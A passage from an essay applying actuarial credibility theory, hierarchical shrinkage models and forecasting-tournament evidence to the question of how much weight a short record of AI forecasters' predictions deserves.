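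The old rule and the new one often give similar weights. Mahler's *An Actuarial Note on Credibility Parameters* (1986) found that they roughly agree when the full-credibility standard is about eight times *k*. A standard of 1,082 claims therefore corresponds to a *k* of about 135.

### When the formula applies

The derivation treats forecasters as exchangeable, meaning that before seeing their records, the observer has no reason to expect one to do better than another. An observer who has such a reason should use the average of a narrower group, as the Swiss tariff did by setting a basic premium by horsepower before counting accidents.

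Skill must also be stable. Bühlmann's proof assumes each customer's risk is the same every year, though the 1966 paper urges actuaries to work on risks that change over time. A forecaster may improve with practice, or may be good at one kind of question and poor at another. Longley-Cook similarly notes that fire insurance data from Oregon may deserve a high weight in setting Oregon's rates and a lower one in setting New York's. A record of forecasting next year's test scores should likewise get less weight in judging a forecast of AGI.

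Finally, the weight *n*/(*n* + *k*) assumes that results are independent given the forecaster's skill. If one surprise spoils three forecasts together, those misses are weaker evidence about skill than three separate misses would be, and the formula gives the record too much weight. Bühlmann noted that replacing *σ*²/*n* with the true variance of the average corrects this. Moving estimates towards the group average still helps when results are correlated. In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) proved that doing so gives a lower expected squared error than using the raw averages in tests of machine-learning programs, where results are correlated because the tests share training data.

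### How far one result moves the estimate

After *n* results, the estimate can be written as (*nx̄* + *km*)/(*n* + *k*). This is what an observer would get by adding *k* imaginary results, all equal to the group average, to the forecaster's record and taking a plain average. A new result *x* adds *x* to the top and 1 to the bottom. Rearranging gives

new estimate = old estimate + (*x* − old estimate) / (*n* + 1 + *k*).

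One result therefore closes a fraction 1/(*n* + 1 + *k*) of the gap between itself and the current estimate.

Suppose a group's mean Brier score is 0.20 and a forecaster's first four forecasts average 0.12, about what four successful forecasts at 65% would score. The forecaster then gives 90% to an event that doesn't happen, for a score of 0.81. The raw average rises from 0.12 to 0.258, so anyone who goes by the record alone will think the forecaster has gone from much better than the group average to much worse. With *k* = 20, the estimate before the miss is (4 × 0.12 + 20 × 0.20)/24 = 0.187. The miss raises it by (0.81 − 0.187)/25 = 0.025, to 0.212.

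| *k* | Weight on own record after five results | Estimate before the miss | Estimate after the miss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw average) | 100% | 0.120 | 0.258 | 0.138 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.164 | 0.229 | 0.065 |
| 20 | 20% | 0.187 | 0.212 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 5% | 0.197 | 0.203 | 0.006 |

The same miss moves the estimate eleven times as far with *k* = 5 as with *k* = 100. For any *k*, it moves the forecaster from better than average to worse than average, because the raw average of all five results is above 0.20. A miss at 60%, which scores 0.36, would have left the forecaster better than average. With *k* = 20, the estimate would have risen only to 0.194. After the 90% miss, four more forecasts averaging 0.12 would bring the estimate back below 0.20 for any *k*.

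The order of the results does not affect the final estimate. With *k* = 20, a miss on the first forecast would raise the estimate from 0.200 to 0.229, and four results averaging 0.12 would then lower it to the same 0.212. An observer who thinks much worse of a forecaster because the miss came last is departing from the formula, unless there is reason to think the forecaster's skill has changed.

### What settles *k*

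The value of *k* depends on how much forecasters differ in skill. A calibrated forecaster who always says 90% scores 0.01 nine times in ten and 0.81 the rest of the time, so the scores have a standard deviation of 0.24. If luck causes about that much variation in everyone's scores, forecasters' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 0.11 when *k* is 5, 0.05 when *k* is 20, and 0.02 when *k* is 100. An observer who thinks the best forecasters are far better than the rest should therefore use a low *k* and react strongly to a miss. If skill follows a bell curve and *k* is 20, the miss in the example lowers the forecaster's estimated rank from about the 60th percentile of the group to about the 41st.

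An estimate of *k* need not be exact. Mahler showed that a value wrong by a factor of two changes the weight by at most 17 percentage points and raises the expected squared error by at most one eighth. Extreme weights can raise the error far more. With five results and a true *k* of 20, the best weight on the forecaster's own record is 20%. Ignoring the record and using the group average raises the expected squared error by a quarter, but using the record alone makes it five times as large. So if *k* is anywhere near 20, ignoring a record of five forecasts is a much smaller mistake than taking it at face value. If *k* is 5, the two mistakes produce the same expected error.

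Bühlmann observed in the 1965 paper that nobody had yet tackled estimating the two variances from data. Open Actuarial Textbooks gives a method that actuaries now use and applies it to two policyholders over three years. One makes 0, 1 and 0 claims, and the other makes 2, 1 and 2. Each policyholder's yearly figures have a variance of 1/3, which is the estimate of *σ*². Their averages, 1/3 and 5/3, have a variance of 8/9, but luck alone would give three-year averages a variance of 1/9. Subtracting that leaves 7/9 as the estimate of *τ*², so *k* is about 0.43, and three years of claims get a weight of 88%.

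The method can also fail. If one policyholder makes 3, 0 and 0 claims and the other 3, 0 and 3, *σ*² is 3 and the averages have a variance of 0.5. The variance expected from luck alone is 1, so the subtraction gives −0.5, which can't be a variance. A comparison of a few AI forecasters with five results each could easily produce a negative number too, so a usable *k* has to come from larger sets of forecasts, such as those from tournaments.

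### Results that carry unequal information

Bühlmann's formula counts every result equally. Bühlmann and Erwin Straub later extended it to results that chance affects to different degrees. Open Actuarial Textbooks gives the example of a company that insures 9 vehicles in one year, 12 in the next and 15 in the third. Chance affects the average number of claims per vehicle less with 15 vehicles than with 9, so each year counts in proportion to its vehicles. The weight becomes *Z* = *w*/(*w* + *k*), where *w* is the total number of vehicle-years, here 36, and *k* now refers to one vehicle in one year.

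In the example, companies average 0.5 claims per vehicle, the variance between companies is 0.05, and the variance due to luck for one vehicle is 0.5, so *k* is 10. This company had 13 claims, or 0.36 per vehicle, and that rate gets a weight of 36/46, or 78%. The estimate is 0.39 claims per vehicle, or about 7 claims if the company insures 18 vehicles the following year.

The extension is useful for forecasters who publish only summary figures. The State of AI Report grades a different number of predictions each year, so an observer using its yearly hit rates should weight each year by its number of predictions. The extension also allows for single results that are noisier than usual, for instance because the outcome depended on a late change to a test's rules. If the luck in the fifth forecast had twice the usual variance, that forecast would count as half a result. With *k* = 20, the miss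 would then move the estimate from 0.187 to 0.199 instead of 0.212, which is still slightly better than the group average. An observer has to set such a weight before knowing the outcome, because people look harder for reasons to discount a forecast by someone they like after it has failed, and a forecaster whose misses all count as half will appear better than they are.

### Rare, extreme scores

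The credibility formula is the best linear rule, meaning the best rule in which the estimate moves in proportion to the result. In some cases it also matches Bayes' rule exactly, such as for a count of hits and misses when the group's miss rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Brier scores suit the formula less well. A forecaster who usually says 90% gets many scores of 0.01 and an occasional 0.81, so the average of a few scores depends mostly on whether they include an 0.81. In the 1966 paper, Bühlmann conjectured that the linear form suits data for which the average contains all the relevant information, and that averaging logarithms might work better for claim sizes.

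Insurers found the same difficulty with large losses. Gisler and Reinhard (1993), in *Robust Credibility*, describe a group of industrial fire risks with one extreme year in ten. When an ordinary year replaced the extreme one, the ten-year average would drop by about 20%, even if the risks had not changed. They propose replacing each customer's average with a "robust" estimate that limits the effect of extreme values. Künsch (1992), in *Robust Methods for Credibility*, also cuts off large claims, at a point that depends on each customer's data. Before either paper, Whitney's committee had left out the part of a catastrophic loss above a certain amount.

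Capping extreme scores is a poor idea for forecasters. Owners have little control over the size of a fire, but forecasters choose how confident to be. Suppose an observer counts any Brier score above 0.36 as 0.36. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70% can expect an average score of 0.171. The same forecaster can improve that to 0.108 by claiming 100%, because a miss at 100% now scores the same as a miss at 70%. With the cap, the Brier score is no longer strictly proper.

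The linear rule also has the opposite fault: it hardly distinguishes a very confident miss from a fairly confident one. In the five-forecast example with *k* = 20, the estimate would be 0.218 after a miss at 99% and 0.212 after a miss at 90%. Yet for the observer who started out 80% sure that a forecaster was calibrated, a miss at 99% lowered that confidence far more than a miss at 90%. Log scores would separate the two misses more widely, but a forecaster who gave 0% to something that happened would have an infinite score, and no value of *k* could make the estimate finite.

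The two approaches differ because a single *k* cannot suit every stated probability. In that observer's population, four forecasters in five are calibrated and the rest are overconfident. When they say 90%, the calibrated ones have a long-run Brier score of 0.09 and the overconfident ones 0.25. Working out the two variances gives a *k* of about 18. At 99%, the long-run scores are 0.01 and 0.29, and *k* is only about 4. At 60%, where the overconfident forecasters' events happen 55% of the time, the scores are 0.24 and 0.25, and *k* is about 600. With *k* matched to the stated probability, the credibility formula and Bayes' rule give exactly the same expected score after one result. (Real forecasters also differ in how much they know, which shows up at 60% too, so the real contrast should be less stark.)

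The two methods diverge as the record grows, even when every forecast states the same probability. The table shows the Brier score an observer should expect on the next 90% forecast after ten 90% forecasts have resolved, starting from an expected score of 0.122.

| Misses in ten forecasts at 90% | Raw average | Credibility formula (*k* = 18) | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.082 | 0.093 |
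| 1 | 0.09 | 0.110 | 0.102 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.139 | 0.127 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.168 | 0.176 |

Under the credibility formula, each additional miss raises the estimate by 0.029. Under Bayes' rule, the first miss raises it by only 0.008, because a calibrated forecaster would usually miss at least once in ten tries, but the third raises it by 0.049. If forecasters differ mainly in overconfidence, the credibility formula raises the estimate too much after the first miss in a record of this length and too little after the third.

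Bayes' rule does better here only because the table assumes exactly two kinds of forecaster whose behavior is known. The credibility formula needs only an average and two variances, which is probably about as much as anyone will know about AI forecasters. Whitney's committee used a compromise that would also suit AI forecasters. It put deaths and permanent total disabilities in one group and all other losses in another, gave each group its own constant, and added the two adjusted rates. An observer can likewise keep separate records for forecasts above and below, say, 90%, with a lower *k* for those above.

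## Hierarchical models for hard questions, shared errors and nested groups

The credibility formula assumes that questions are about equally hard and that each miss has its own cause. Hierarchical models can relax both assumptions. They describe results in layers, with each result varying around the forecaster's skill and each forecaster's skill varying around a group average, and they estimate all the layers together.

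### Three ways to use a group

The classic demonstration, in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975), uses 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season. Efron and Morris used those 45 attempts to predict each player's batting average, the share of attempts that produce a hit, for the rest of the season. Roberto Clemente had the highest early average, 0.400, and the average of all 18 players was 0.265.

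A case study for the statistical software Stan uses the same data to compare three approaches. "No pooling" treats the players as unrelated, which amounts to assuming that skill varies infinitely between them, and predicts that each will keep his current average. "Complete pooling" treats them as equally good and predicts 0.265 for everyone. "Partial pooling" lets the players differ but uses all 18 records to estimate each one.

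| Method | Prediction for Clemente (actual: 0.346) | Total squared error, 18 players |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 0.400 | 0.077 |
| Complete pooling | 0.265 | 0.024 |
| Partial pooling | 0.290 | 0.022 |

*Contributions of Carl Morris in sports analytics, a memorium* (Albert, 2024) gives the errors for no pooling and partial pooling, and the error for complete pooling can be calculated from the published averages. Partial pooling was more accurate than the player's own average for 15 of the 18 players. But most of the gain came from using the group average, and predicting that average for every player would have been almost as accurate.

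Efron and Morris used a method that Willard James and Charles Stein had published in 1961. It moves every average the same fraction of the way towards the group's, and the data set the fraction. Let *V* be the sum of the players' squared distances from the group average, divided by the variance that luck gives to a single player's average. With *N* players, the weight on a player's own record is

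*Z* = 1 − (*N* − 3)/*V*.

If players differ a lot, *V* is large and *Z* is close to 1. In the baseball data, *V* was about 19, so *Z* was 0.21.

This is the credibility formula with the group average and *k* estimated from the same records. A weight of 21% after 45 attempts corresponds to a *k* of about 170. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (Fairall and Glinnan, 2026) derives the same best weight for the simplest hierarchical model, which has one group with a known average.

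James and Stein's result is stronger than the derivation of the credibility formula in one respect, because it doesn't assume that skill follows a particular distribution. Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, states the theorem for four or more independent averages whose random errors follow the same bell curve. Whatever the true values are, the method has a lower expected total squared error than the raw averages. The theorem covers only the total, so the method can still do worse than the raw averages for some individuals.

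### Allowing for hard questions

Forecasting questions are not a fairly uniform test, as 45 attempts in baseball are. In *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues point out that it is hard to compare two weather forecasters if one predicts rain in Seattle and the other in Phoenix. *An IRT forecasting model* notes that a forecaster can also get a good average Brier score by picking easy events. Since AI forecasters mostly choose their own questions, their raw averages have this problem too.

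A hierarchical model handles it by adding a term for the question:

score = overall mean + forecaster skill + question difficulty + residual.

The overall mean is the average score of all forecasters on all questions. Forecaster skill is how far one forecaster's long-run average is from that mean. With Brier scores, lower is better, so a skilled forecaster has a negative value. Question difficulty is how much worse than usual everyone does on one question, whether because it looked hard beforehand or because the outcome surprised them all. The residual is whatever is left, such as the effect of a lucky guess or of a fact only this forecaster knew.

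The forecaster in the earlier example averaged a Brier score of 0.12 on its first four questions, when the group averaged 0.20, and then scored 0.81 on a failed 90% forecast. If nearly everyone missed the fifth question and the others averaged 0.70 on it, its difficulty is 0.50. If the forecaster's skill is −0.02, the model splits the 0.81 into 0.20 for the group average, −0.02 for skill, 0.50 for difficulty and a remainder of 0.13, so most of the bad score comes from the question.

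With enough peers, an observer can get nearly the same result by subtracting the peers' average score on each question from the forecaster's, which removes the overall mean and the question's difficulty. The forecaster then has four results that are 0.08 better than peers and one that is 0.11 worse. Removing the difficulty also removes some of the luck, so *k* should be lower than for raw scores. If this halves the variance due to luck, a *k* of 20 becomes 10. Before the miss, the estimate is 4 × 0.08/(4 + 10), or 0.023 better than average. After it, the estimate is (0.32 − 0.11)/(5 + 10), or 0.014 better.

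The miss removes about two-fifths of the forecaster's estimated advantage but leaves the estimate better than average. An observer who compared the 0.81 with the usual 0.20 would have counted the miss as 0.61 worse than average and, with the same *k*, lowered the estimate to 0.019 worse than average.

Merkle and colleagues fitted a richer version to data from a geopolitical forecasting tournament, using 241 people who answered nearly all of 133 yes-or-no questions. In their model, a question becomes easier as its deadline approaches, so forecasting it a year ahead is harder than forecasting it the week before. The model also has a parameter for how much skill matters on each question. If skilled and unskilled forecasters do equally well on a question, a miss on it is no evidence about skill, however bad the score.

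The adjustment is less reliable when there are few peers. If only four others answered the question, the luck in their average adds a quarter to the variance of the peer-relative score and raises *k* from 10 to 12.5. The peers may also be unusually good or bad, so a full model estimates everyone's skill and every question's difficulty at once.

That works only if something links the questions. ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting systems, adjusts its scores for question difficulty, according to Epoch AI. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that its superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, answered one fixed set of questions in mid-2024, while AI systems now answer entirely different ones. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison. Its limited objection is still sound, because any error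 in the estimated relative difficulty of the two sets distorts the measured gap between people and machines.

Peer-relative scores measure how good a forecaster is compared with others, so they are the right scores for someone choosing whom to follow. They leave out what matters most to someone deciding whether to rely on any forecast at all, which is that a question everybody missed is evidence against the whole group. In the example, the forecaster keeps a small lead over peers who have just averaged 0.70, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

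### Misses with a common cause

Subtracting the peers' average removes the effect of a surprise that hits everyone equally, but not of one that hits a single forecaster several times. Suppose a forecaster bases ten predictions on the assumption that computing power will double every six months. If growth is slower, all ten may fail because of that one mistake, while peers who assumed slower growth do well.

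The amount of information in such a record depends on the correlation *ρ* between results, measured around the forecaster's own long-run average. If every pair of results has the same correlation, the average of *n* results has a variance of *σ*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]/*n*, instead of *σ*²/*n* for independent ones. The record is therefore as informative as a smaller number of independent results, the effective sample size:

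*n*ₑ = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

| Results | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.3 | *ρ* = 0.5 | *ρ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The effective number of results never exceeds 1/*ρ*, however many there are. When the correlation *ρ* is 0.5, a hundred predictions give an observer no more information than two independent ones.

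The credibility factor becomes *n*ₑ/(*n*ₑ + *k*). Suppose each of the ten predictions scores 0.11 worse than peers and *k* is 10. If their errors are independent, the record gets a weight of 50% and the estimate is 0.055 worse than average. If the correlation is 0.9, the weight is 10% and the estimate is 0.011 worse, about the same as the 0.010 from a single miss of that size.

The 15 first-year predictions in *AI 2027* count as about ten independent predictions if the seven about computing power have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and the other eight are independent.

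Correlation can also make an average score look more reliable than it is. When ten predictions fail together, their scores are similar, so an observer who estimates the role of luck from the spread within the record will think the average is precise. At a correlation of 0.9, the variance within the record is on average only a tenth of the true variance. Corani and colleagues correct for this when comparing machine-learning programs. They cite a proof that no unbiased estimate of the correlation exists in their setting, so they set it from the design of the tests, at 0.1 when each test holds back a tenth of the data. An observer of AI forecasters will likewise have to judge the correlation from the forecasters' stated reasons.

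This may be too lenient, since choosing a bad assumption is itself poor forecasting, but that depends on which forecasts the observer wants to judge next. The shared mistake is weak evidence about the forecaster's work on other subjects but strong evidence about new forecasts that rest on the same assumption.

Suppose again that *k* is 10 and that all ten predictions score 0.11 worse than peers, but now with a correlation of 0.5. For questions unrelated to the assumption, the record gets a weight of 15%, and the expected scores are 0.017 worse than average. For new forecasts that rest on the assumption, the shared error carries over in full, so the weight is (*τ*² + *ρσ*²)/[*τ*² + *ρσ*² + (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*n*], or 92%, and the expected scores are 0.10 worse. After a cluster of misses, it is therefore useful to check whether the forecaster has dropped the assumption. If it has, 0.017 is the better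 guide to its future scores.

### Groups within groups

A single average for all forecasters is a crude starting point if some kinds of forecaster do better than others. *Bayesball* (Jensen, Shirley and Wyner, 2009) addresses the same problem in baseball, where fielders' chances of making a catch depend on their position. It gives each position its own average and spread of skill, and pulls each player's estimate towards the average for that position. This matters most for players with little data. In 2005, the number of fly balls per centre fielder ranged from 1 to 531.

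A further level pulls each group's average towards the average of all forecasters, so that a small group's average isn't trusted too much. Suppose a group has six members with five results each, and their raw peer-relative scores average 0.04 better than those of all forecasters. Let *k* be 10 for differences within the group, and suppose the variance in skill between groups is half the variance between members of one group.

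In units where the variance of skill within groups is 1, the variance between groups is 0.5 and the variance due to luck in a single result is 10. A member's average over five results has variance 1 + 10/5 = 3 around the group's true average, so the average of six members has variance 3/6 = 0.5. That equals the variance between groups, so the group's own average gets half the weight, and the group is estimated to be 0.02 better than the average of all forecasters. With only two members, the weight would be a quarter and the estimate 0.01.

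The forecaster with four good results and one miss has a raw average 0.042 better than peers. Membership in this group makes the estimate ⅓ × 0.042 + ⅔ × 0.02, or 0.027 better than average. The estimate was 0.014 with the group at zero, so being in a good group raises it by 0.013, slightly more than the miss lowered it.

One member's miss also lowers the estimates for the others. If a member scores 0.11 worse than peers instead of 0.08 better, the estimate for each of the other five falls by about 0.002. Efron describes the baseball version as a paradox, because Clemente's hits raise the prediction for Thurman Munson even though neither man's batting affects the other's. The prediction rises because each player's results are evidence about how good such players generally are. Colleagues who share a model or a set of assumptions are connected more directly, so the six of them count as fewer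 than six independent forecasters in an estimate of the group's average.

Groups can share a bias as well as a level of skill. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, studied more than 2,300 forecasters who rated their own expertise from 1 to 5. They estimated one bias for each level of expertise, a number that multiplies the log odds. A bias of 2 turns odds of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1, so a group says 90% when it should say 75%. The model could include a separate bias for each person, centred on the group's, but the median forecaster made only one prediction per question, which Satopää and colleagues judged too little to estimate individual biases accurately. Similarly, if AI forecasters have only five resolved predictions each, an observer may be able to tell that a certain kind is overconfident but can hardly measure how overconfident one of them is.

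### When *k* itself is uncertain

All these calculations treat *k* as known, but the baseball data left it very uncertain. If the 18 players had been equally good, luck alone would have given *V* an average of 17, with a standard deviation of about 6. The actual value was 19, so 18 players with 45 attempts each were too few to show that they differed in skill at all. A 90% confidence interval for the weight on a player's own record runs from 0 to 54%, so *k* could be anything from about 38 upwards.

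Adding more groups improves the estimate of the variance between them, but slowly. Efron and Morris also estimated how common toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, was in 36 cities in El Salvador. Their plausible range for the variance between cities ran from 0.0040 to 0.0372, a factor of nine. For a city whose own rate had a standard error of 0.073, the weight on that rate could be anywhere from 43% to 87%. *k* would be just as uncertain for 36 forecasters with records of similar quality.

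Estimates from thousands of cases are steadier, though not exact. *Learning from a lot* (2017) added 10,000 simulated players to the 18 real ones and estimated the variance in skill at 0.00195, when the true value was 0.00166.

The Bayesian solution is to treat *k* as another unknown. The Stan case study does this in a model of hits and misses, where *κ* serves as *k*. The model starts with a broad range of possible values for *κ*, gives more weight to those that fit all the players' records, and averages the predictions over the range.

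An observer who is unsure about *k* should average the weights rather than the values of *k*. Suppose *k* is equally likely to be 3, 10 or 40. With five results, the weights on the forecaster's own record are 63%, 33% and 11%, and they average 36%. For the forecaster whose raw average is 0.042 better than peers, this gives an estimate of 0.015 better, close to the 0.014 for a *k* of 10. Using the average *k*, about 18, gives a weight of only 22% and an estimate of 0.009.

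Averaging also shows how uncertain the estimate is. Depending on *k*, it ranges from 0.005 to 0.026 better than average, and luck in the five results adds uncertainty at each value of *k*. The forecaster is probably a little better than average, but the estimate is too uncertain to rank the forecaster precisely against others.

Outside evidence can narrow the range. The Stan case study notes that records of players with as many as 10,000 attempts have shown that batters differ in skill, which the 18 short records could not establish. Similarly, an observer can start with a range for *k* from tournaments and adjust it slightly using the few AI records.

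### When pooling misleads

Partial pooling lowers the average error across a group, but it can raise the error for someone far from the centre. Fairall and Glinnan give the exact condition. If a forecaster's true long-run average is *μ* and the centre is *m*, pooling has a higher expected squared error than the forecaster's raw average when

(*μ* − *m*)² > [(1 + *Z*)/(1 − *Z*)] × *σ*²/*n*.

With *Z* = *n*/(*n* + *k*), the right-hand side simplifies to (2 + *k*/*n*)*τ*². For five results and a *k* of 10, that is 4*τ*², so pooling increases the expected squared error only for forecasters whose skill is more than two standard deviations from the centre. If skill follows a bell curve, that is about 5% of them. For a forecaster three standard deviations out, pooling more than doubles the expected squared error, from 2*τ*² to 4.2*τ*².

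Efron named this the "Clemente problem" because the method pulled Clemente's estimate down towards those of less talented players, even though fans knew from earlier seasons that he was an exceptional hitter. Pooling was still almost as accurate for Clemente as using his raw average. It predicted 0.290, which was 0.056 below his actual average of 0.346, while his raw average of 0.400 was 0.054 too high.

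As a compromise, Efron and Morris tried limiting how far pooling could move any player's estimate from his early average. In one version the limit was 0.68 standard errors, which gave a much better prediction for Clemente, 0.351. But it gave a worse one for Munson, who started at 0.178 and went on to hit 0.316. Full pooling predicted 0.244 for him, and the limited version only 0.218. You can't tell from an early record whether a player is exceptional or has just been lucky or unlucky, so a limit that improves predictions for players like Clemente will also keep predictions for players like Munson too close to their bad starts.

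Pericchi and Pérez (2011), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, trace the problem to the assumption that skill follows a bell curve, which makes very unusual players almost impossible. Under that assumption, the pull towards the centre grows in proportion to a player's distance from it. They replace the bell curve with distributions that have heavier tails, which allow more extreme cases. With the double exponential distribution, the pull stops growing beyond a certain distance. With the Cauchy distribution, it eventually shrinks, so the group has almost no effect on the estimate for a player whose record conflicts with it strongly. Players near the centre are pulled slightly more than under the bell curve. On the baseball data, the Cauchy versions reduced the prediction error by up to 7%.

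Heavier tails make little difference to a record of five forecasts. In the earlier example with raw Brier scores, the failed 90% forecast brought the forecaster's average to 0.258, against 0.20 for the group. If the standard deviation of a single score due to luck is 0.24, that gap is about half a standard error, far too small to suggest that the forecaster is unusual. The choice of distribution starts to matter when a forecaster has dozens of scores that are consistently far better or worse than everyone else's.

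A badly chosen centre is a bigger danger for short records, because it affects everyone in the group. With five results and a *k* of 10, two-thirds of the estimate comes from the centre. If an observer compares a specialist with the general public, and specialists are 0.06 better, the estimate for the specialist will be 0.04 too pessimistic. That is more than four times the effect of the miss in the peer-relative example, which moved the estimate from 0.023 to 0.014. An observer with limited time will usually gain more from finding the right comparison group than from studying one miss.

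Pooling also misleads if skill changes and the model assumes that it doesn't. In a study of Ty Cobb, who played from 1905 to 1928, Carl Morris let Cobb's batting ability follow a smooth curve over the seasons. Albert refitted the model and found a 76% probability that Cobb's true ability exceeded 0.400 in at least one season. Estimating such a curve takes many seasons of data, which no AI forecaster has.

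Discounting old results is simpler when the record is short. Suppose each result counts 90% as much as the one after it. The four good results and the miss then have a total weight of 4.1 instead of 5. With *k* = 10, the miss lowers the estimate from 0.020 to 0.010 better than average, a slightly larger drop than without discounting. Discounting matters more for a long record because the total weight can never exceed 10. With *k* = 10, the forecaster's own record would therefore never get more than half the weight in the estimate, even after hundreds of forecasts.

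So heavily discounting older results throws away useful evidence if skill is stable. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, report growing evidence that forecasters with accurate records tend to stay accurate. That supports a mild discount by default, and a stronger one for a forecaster who has changed methods or moved to a new kind of question. The observer should choose the rate before seeing the latest result.

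## Simulations and tournaments that separate skill from luck

The examples so far assumed a value of *k*. Data from forecasting tournaments can replace that assumption with an estimate, but nobody in a tournament knows the true probability of an event, so nobody can be certain which forecaster is better. Simulations avoid this problem because the experimenter knows the true probabilities and which forecaster is better.

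### Races against a perfect forecaster

In *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, Bosse, then at Metaculus, simulated one perfect forecaster and four noisy ones. A computer drew 1,000 random probabilities between 0 and 1 and used each to decide whether an event happened. The perfect forecaster stated the true probability, and the others stated it with a random error. Bosse added the errors to the log odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), because a shift of five percentage points matters more near the extremes. Going from 50% to 55% moves the odds from 1:1 to about 1.2:1, but going from 94.5% to 99.5% moves them from about 17:1 to 199:1.

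The errors had standard deviations of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. With a standard deviation of 0.5, forecasts were off by 6.5 percentage points on average. Bosse ran the simulation 1,000 times and compared the forecasters' average log scores, then used a paired t-test to check whether the gap between two forecasters' scores on the same questions was larger than chance would usually produce.

Over 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and the forecaster with half as much noise beat the perfect one about 24% of the time. Even with 100 questions, the test detected a fairly large difference less than half the time.

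Suppose an observer knows that one of two forecasters is perfect and the other is the noisiest, but not which is which. After 50 questions, the observer should be 92% sure that the one with the better score is the perfect one, or 76% sure if the imperfect one is only half as noisy as that. After five questions, a bell-curve approximation lowers those figures to about 67% and 59%. By the same approximation, the t-test would need about 200 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the noisiest forecaster, and about 800 for the one half as noisy.

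A reader's comment on the essay gives an example that needs no simulation. In it, every event has a 45% chance of happening. One forecaster always says 45%, and a worse one always says 55%. The worse forecaster gets the better score whenever more than half the events happen. The chance of that is 41% with five events, 24% with 51, and 8% with 201.

Another reader asked whether a difference matters if 100 questions can't reveal it. Bosse replied that being consistently off by ten percentage points does matter. The answer depends on how many more forecasts the observer will use. The noisiest forecaster's average log score was 0.581, against 0.501 for the perfect one. That gap adds up over hundreds of decisions, but luck will usually outweigh it in the next one.

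### Ranking election forecasters

Forecasters of rare events have to wait much longer for evidence. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) compared skilled forecasters with a pundit who picks winners by tossing a coin. They calculated how many elections must pass before the forecaster is 95% likely to have called more of them correctly.

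| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight had called three of the previous four elections correctly, a rate of 75%.

These waits are long partly because 95% is a demanding standard. After four elections, a forecaster with 75% accuracy is ahead of the coin-tosser 66% of the time and behind 13% of the time. If one is ahead and an observer doesn't know which of the two is skilled, the odds are 5 to 1 that it's the leader. That is useful evidence for someone who has to choose now.

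Forecasters with similar accuracy are much harder to separate. Suppose the favourite really has an 89% chance in every election, and one forecaster always says 89% while another always says 85%. Grimmer and colleagues found that the first would need 2,588 years for a 95% chance of having the better Brier score. Each win by the favourite is only 1.05 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second.

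Election forecasters also predict the result in each state, but the same polling error can make many state forecasts wrong together. As in any correlated record, adding states therefore soon stops making the measured accuracy more precise, and after that only adding elections does.

Grimmer and colleagues also ran a more realistic simulation, treating FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and generating 4,000 years of elections from it. With state-level Brier scores, it took between 14 and 22 elections to distinguish the true model from four rivals. With errors in the national electoral vote, 1,000 elections were not enough to distinguish it from *The Economist*'s model. Real comparisons would take longer, because the simulation assumed that politics never changes.

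The actual record shows that a short run can easily mislead. In 2008 and 2012, poll-based forecasts missed the two-party vote share by an average of 0.5 percentage points, while forecasts based on economic and political conditions missed it by 1.7. In 2016 and 2020, the poll-based forecasts did worse, with an average miss of 1.2 points compared with 0.3. Over all four elections, the two methods were almost equal, with average misses of 0.9 points for the poll-based forecasts and 1.0 for the others.

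### Skill that lasts for years

Tournaments make up for the shortage of events by asking the same people many short-term questions. The best-known evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting competition held by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, from 2011 to 2015. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues studied 743 of the project's forecasters over the first two years. Each made at least 30 predictions, and on average they answered 121 of the 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date.

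Even in this skilled group, the average forecaster was on the right side of 50% on only 75% of days, so a record of four successes and one miss would not have stood out.

Forecasters chose their own questions, so Mellers and colleagues standardised each Brier score by calculating how many standard deviations it was from the average across forecasters on that question. They then calculated Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how strongly scores on one set of questions would correlate with scores on another set of the same size. Alpha was 0.88, whereas it would be close to zero if accuracy were all luck.

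The researchers also tested whether early results predicted later ones. After the first 25 questions had closed, when people had answered 15 on average, the researchers picked the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters. On the remaining questions, the two groups' average scores differed by 0.54 standard deviations. An average of 15 results per person was therefore enough to pick out a group that would do better for the next two years, but not to be sure that any one member would.

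Individual rankings varied more from year to year. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, report that forecasters' ranks correlated at 0.37 between the project's second and third years and at 0.44 between the third and fourth. In the project's prediction markets, where people traded on outcomes instead of stating probabilities, the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.18. Where both exist, stated probabilities are therefore a better basis than betting profits for judging skill from a short record.

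### How quickly a record becomes useful

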